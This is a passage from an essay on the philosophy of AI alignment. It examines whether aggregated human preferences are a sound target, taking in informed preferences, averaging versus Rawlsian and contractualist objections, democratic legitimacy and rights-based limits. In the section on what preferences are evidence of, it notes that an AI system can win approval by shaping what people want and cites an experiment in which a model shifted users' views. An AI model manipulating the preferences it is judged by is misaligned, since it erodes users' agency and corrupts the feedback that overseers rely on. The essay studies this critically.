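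The claim that a system should answer to everyone it affects is easier to defend than the claim that it should answer only to its users. Who is affected depends on the decision. Users can reasonably choose the length of their own summaries, but other people have a legitimate interest in how a chatbot writes about them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a similar point, treating collective control of AI as partly a question of who participates at each stage and which design decisions they can influence.

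### What are preferences evidence of?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which treats alignment as satisfying preferences. On this view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values, but it can be misleading.

One reason is that people answer the question they are asked. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be good evidence of what they would enjoy, but they are poor evidence of whether users think the chatbot should do it, all things considered, because nobody asked them about the writers whose work is copyrighted. Raters who judge which answer is more "harmless" are instead asked to apply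 a standard, so their choices may be weak evidence of what they want for themselves.

People can also want things that are bad for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of preferring flattery over truth and quick answers over real understanding. People may also lower their expectations to fit their circumstances. Someone used to dismissive officials might be satisfied with a curt, unhelpful answer about welfare benefits, and a distribution of preferences would record that satisfaction like any other.

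An AI system can produce the preferences that its developer then measures. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency is indistinguishable from one that wins approval by shaping what they want.

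Some preferences can't be expressed as a set of weights on criteria because they depend on conditions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that PRISM's participants often attached conditions to their preferences, for example that a chatbot should do something only on request, or only in a way that suits the user's age.

Different ways of measuring a preference can give different answers. Baum discusses a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses relative to present ones. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which values the future more than the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car learning her preferences would infer that she wants speed if it relied on her driving, but that she wants to save energy if it asked her how she ought to drive, and either answer could be defended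 as her true view.

#### Informed and laundered preferences

A defender of preferences can accept much of this and propose informed preferences as the target instead, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Suppose 40% of people prefer an answer that recommends a certain supplement, but three quarters of them do so only because they wrongly believe it works. The informed share is then 10%. Researchers could estimate such shares by telling a random half of the raters the facts and comparing the two halves' choices.

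Laundering preferences goes further by excluding those that shouldn't count even when they are well informed, such as a wish to see someone suffer. Even Harsanyi, who defended adding up people's utilities, wanted to exclude preferences that arise from sadism, envy or malice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution. The idea works well when someone's preferences change because they have learned something, but it is less helpful when they take up a new way of life and come to care about different things, because neither set of preferences is better informed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, but someone would have to choose how much weight each self gets.

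Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks most people would say Benatar's views were better before he took up philosophy. Reflecting in groups has other risks, such as groupthink. A designer who wants idealised preferences must therefore decide how people should reflect, for how long, and with whom.

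Laundering preferences, or leaving some of them out, is a further difficulty for preferentists because deciding which ones to leave out is a moral judgment that the preferences themselves can't justify. If the designer has to make that judgment, preferences are no longer the basis of the system's ethics.

Still, the critics haven't shown that developers can do without preferences. Values are hard to measure too. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as stable principles that explain people's choices across situations, and describes preferences as often more superficial. But when several language models rated how strongly the same texts expressed a value, they disagreed about whether 48% of the texts supported or opposed it. When the models ranked the texts instead, they disagreed about 29%. Replacing preferences with someone's account of people's true values also gives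 power to whoever writes the account, and people usually know things about their own lives that experts don't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that preferences can guide a system in narrow contexts where people are used to trading one good against another, such as buying groceries or weighing correctness against verbosity in homework help. The distribution of weights people give to candour and brevity in business advice is a reasonable guide for the same reason. The evidence that preferences are a good guide is much weaker for questions such as whether a chatbot should encourage a lonely user to rely on it.

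### Anonymity and individual complaints

An estimate of a population's preferences has some moral advantages over a set of personal profiles. If the analyst gives every rater the same total weight, a professor's preferences count no more than a cleaner's. Dong and Zeng's method doesn't require identifying who made each decision, so a developer can use it without storing a file on each person. Designs that link two comparisons from the same rater reveal a little more, but a temporary code would be enough to link them.

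Yet people can have complaints that a distribution doesn't record. In the college-advice example, one student needed to hear about the Pell Grant. A good estimate might show that 5% of users care a great deal about financial aid information, but it wouldn't show that she was one of them, that she missed a deadline, or why the information mattered. If another 5% care just as much about the chatbot having a cheerful tone, the two groups look equally important in the histogram, even if the first group has a much better reason for what it wants.

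This matters on any view that requires developers to justify a system to the people it affects. A speaker at the University of Oxford argued that common accounts of alignment neglect this requirement, especially in societies where people disagree about values. Telling the student that the system reflects her preferences in exactly the right proportion doesn't give her a reason to accept what it did to her. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise argues that a system trained to maximise raters' approval is aligned with its training procedure, but not necessarily with justice.

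Anonymous data don't rule out a remedy, though. Voters cast secret ballots but can still complain to their representatives, sue the government or organise a protest. A developer could estimate preferences from anonymous data and run a separate process in which people who choose to identify themselves explain what went wrong. The developer would have to judge complaints by the reasons people gave, rather than by how many others shared their preferences.

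### Is it fair to average?

Harsanyi's theorem implies that, under certain conditions, society's preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem also assumes everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi used a thought experiment in which you choose a policy without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If you don't mind risk, you will choose the policy with the highest average utility.

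Suppose a change to the college chatbot would make 95 people in every 100 slightly better off, by 0.02 each, and the other five much worse off, by 0.3 each. The gains add up to 1.9 and the losses to 1.5, an average gain of 0.004 per person, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept the change.

John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. The five students get nothing in return for their loss. Rawls also thought that people who didn't know their place in society would protect themselves against the worst positions rather than gamble in the way Harsanyi described.

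T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives the five a more direct reply to Harsanyi. Under this theory, we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and we test a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives. Each of the five can object to losing 0.3, while the strongest objection any individual on the other side can make is to missing out on 0.02. The chatbot should therefore keep mentioning the grant.

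#### Replies from the defenders of averaging

The 95 are separate people too, and comparing objections one at a time seems to ignore how many people hold them. Suppose each of the 95 would gain 0.29 instead of 0.02. Their total gain would be about 27.6 against a total loss of 1.5, but a strict one-to-one comparison would still favour the five. Many people find that result harder to accept than averaging.

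Averaging also looks fairer when a developer makes many decisions. If each change harmed a different, randomly chosen 5% of people, about three quarters of everyone would be better off after 100 changes, and almost everyone would be after 10,000. People could reasonably accept the policy in advance. But if the same five people lost every time, each would be worse off by 30 after 100 changes. A developer can't distinguish these cases from mean weights alone, but can with an estimate of how people's preferences on different topics are correlated. This is a good moral reason to estimate the whole distribution even if the developer intends to maximise the average.

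A developer might also keep the weighted sum but make the weights unequal. In the original example, giving each of the five 1.3 times as much weight as each other person would reverse the result. But the developer would then largely be conceding Rawls's point, because the reason for the extra weight has to come from outside the preference data.

All these sums assume that one person's 0.3 is comparable with another's. Sometimes the comparison is easy. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one person would find a mask inconvenient and another would become seriously ill if the first didn't wear one. They argue that even easy comparisons need a moral justification.

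*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes ranking one answer above another only if everybody does, which avoids comparing people's utilities. In the clustered population, this rule puts the middling answer above the other two. The rule becomes less useful as disagreement grows, and in the split population it ranks nothing because people disagree about every pair of answers.

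Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to look for standards people can agree on rather than a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. People who disagree on how to rank outcomes might still agree that an assistant should not help one user harm another. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This again raises the question of who works out what people would agree to. A preference distribution could help by showing which groups are likely to object and how large they are, but not whether their objections are reasonable.

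### From what people want to what a system should do

Even if standing, measurement and aggregation were all settled, the fact that 70% of people wanted a chatbot to do something wouldn't mean it should. Kazeev and Phan (2026) press this objection in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, arguing that even coherent preferences that people locally regard as legitimate often damage the societies that hold them. Where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, a chatbot that matched local preferences would help people arrange bribes.

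One reply is that crowds are wise, but Condorcet's jury theorem supports following the majority, not reproducing the whole distribution of preferences. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority has about a 74% chance, and this approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With a 49% chance per voter, the majority's chance falls to about 26%. Real voters also influence each other, so their judgments aren't fully independent. Baum adds that claiming that crowds give better results requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd.

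It would also be a mistake to read the distribution as a measure of moral uncertainty. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines competing values or uncertain judgments, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote about standing.) Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that an action is seriously wrong, with a value of −10, and a 70% chance that it is mildly good, with a value of 1. Its expected value is

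0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 1 = −2.3

so a cautious developer might avoid it. But 30% of people believing that something is wrong doesn't make it 30% likely to be wrong.

#### Can a fair process fill the gap?

A more promising reply is based on legitimacy and doesn't require the population to be right. People disagree deeply about morality, and nobody can prove their own view to everyone else. If everyone affected has a fair say, the result may be legitimate even if it is mistaken, meaning that those who lose still have reason to accept it.

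In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) find this argument incomplete. They think its most promising version is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the designers are forcing their values on people and need to justify doing so. If customers can easily use another assistant or go to the shop themselves, nobody has coerced them. A dominant chatbot therefore needs more democratic backing than one with many competitors. Making sure that people have alternatives is another way to avoid coercion.

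Even where coercion is a real threat, any democratic procedure contains moral assumptions, such as the equality of voters, that some people reject. A second procedure to justify the first would face the same objection. If the procedure includes only what everyone can agree on, the result may contain too little to guide an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them.

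These difficulties affect all democratic institutions, most of which seem legitimate enough despite them. The more serious problem is that estimating a preference distribution is hardly a democratic process. Paid raters choose between answers that a company has written, often without knowing what the company will do with the results. They can't propose a different question, hear each other's reasons, or remove the people in charge. Steingrüber and Baum regard reinforcement learning from human feedback as a technique for putting standards into a system, and say that somebody still has to decide, democratically or otherwise, what the standards should be.

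*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) agrees that preserving a distribution of values is sometimes insufficient, and calls for procedural justice. But the Nash rule it offers, which multiplies people's utilities together, is another way of processing preferences and doesn't give anyone a voice in the procedure.

Law comes closer to what the argument needs. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends it as a guide because lawmaking in democracies is, at least in principle, transparent, accountable and open to the public, which few alignment methods are. However, laws don't cover most of what a chatbot has to decide, and many of its users live under governments they can't vote out. Estimated preferences might reasonably fill in details the law leaves open.

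On the procedural argument, Baum concludes that consulting society at most reduces how much designers impose their own views. He is harsher about designers who hope consultation will spare them from thinking about ethics, since they still have to choose who counts and how.

### Harmful preferences and the limits set by rights

The best argument for representing preferences in proportion to how common they are comes from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from AI-Humanity, uses this theory to argue that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that randomness can play a part. If two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin gives each an equal chance. The same reasoning supports sampling stories in proportion to people's tastes, so that people with minority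 tastes sometimes get what they like.

But not every preference is a claim. Someone who enjoys stories that demean an ethnic minority has no claim on a chatbot to produce them, so fairness doesn't require giving such preferences their share. The people the stories demean do have a claim, and it doesn't depend on how many of them there are.

Population shares can hide that claim almost completely. Suppose 2% of people belong to a group that a certain phrase insults, and all of them judge it harmful. Of the other 98%, only 30% notice anything wrong. The share of the population that considers the phrase harmful is

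0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 30% ≈ 31%

A system that copied the population's judgments would treat the insult as harmless more than two thirds of the time. A representative sample is the wrong sample when a harm affects some people more directly than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking the people most directly affected, who also tend to know most about the harm, and in some cases giving certain people a veto. For example, copyright holders could reject the copying of their work.

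Representing a harmful preference is easier to defend when the system only describes it, as in a simulated survey of prejudice, than when the system acts on it. For example, a system can report that 20% of people would refuse to rent to immigrants without helping a landlord refuse them 20% of the time.

Kazeev and Phan propose constraints that people's preferences can't override, however widely shared. The system should be as competent as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these constraints, it can adapt to people's language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. For instance, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Kazeev and Phan would apply these constraints even to the result of a fair negotiation, since negotiators with bad values might agree on something bad.

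However, someone has to set the floor, and this one depends partly on the law. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that some governments require models to endorse particular claims. If a required claim is false, a developer can't satisfy both the law and the other constraints, and must either obey or leave the market. A floor based on lawfulness also offers little protection where the law permits discrimination. Rights against serious harm and unequal treatment are a better basis for protecting minorities, because they don't depend on what a majority or a government currently wants.

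Rights still leave many questions open, and preferences can help settle them. Rights often conflict, as when one person's privacy limits what another may publish, and people who respect both rights may disagree about where the limit should be. A developer could use estimated preferences to choose among the acceptable limits, giving extra attention to the people with the most to lose.

Even within those limits, a developer should be careful about claiming to speak for the public. Shirali and colleagues defend training on average reward, but they say that nobody should use the resulting models to elicit or represent a population's aggregate preferences, even when averaging is appropriate and the estimate is consistent. Their reason is that patterns in people's behaviour don't necessarily reflect their interests or values. They regard the trained model as "a functional tool for decision-making".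 A company could therefore use the distribution to choose its chatbot's default tone, but couldn't cite the chatbot's answers as evidence that the public supports a policy.
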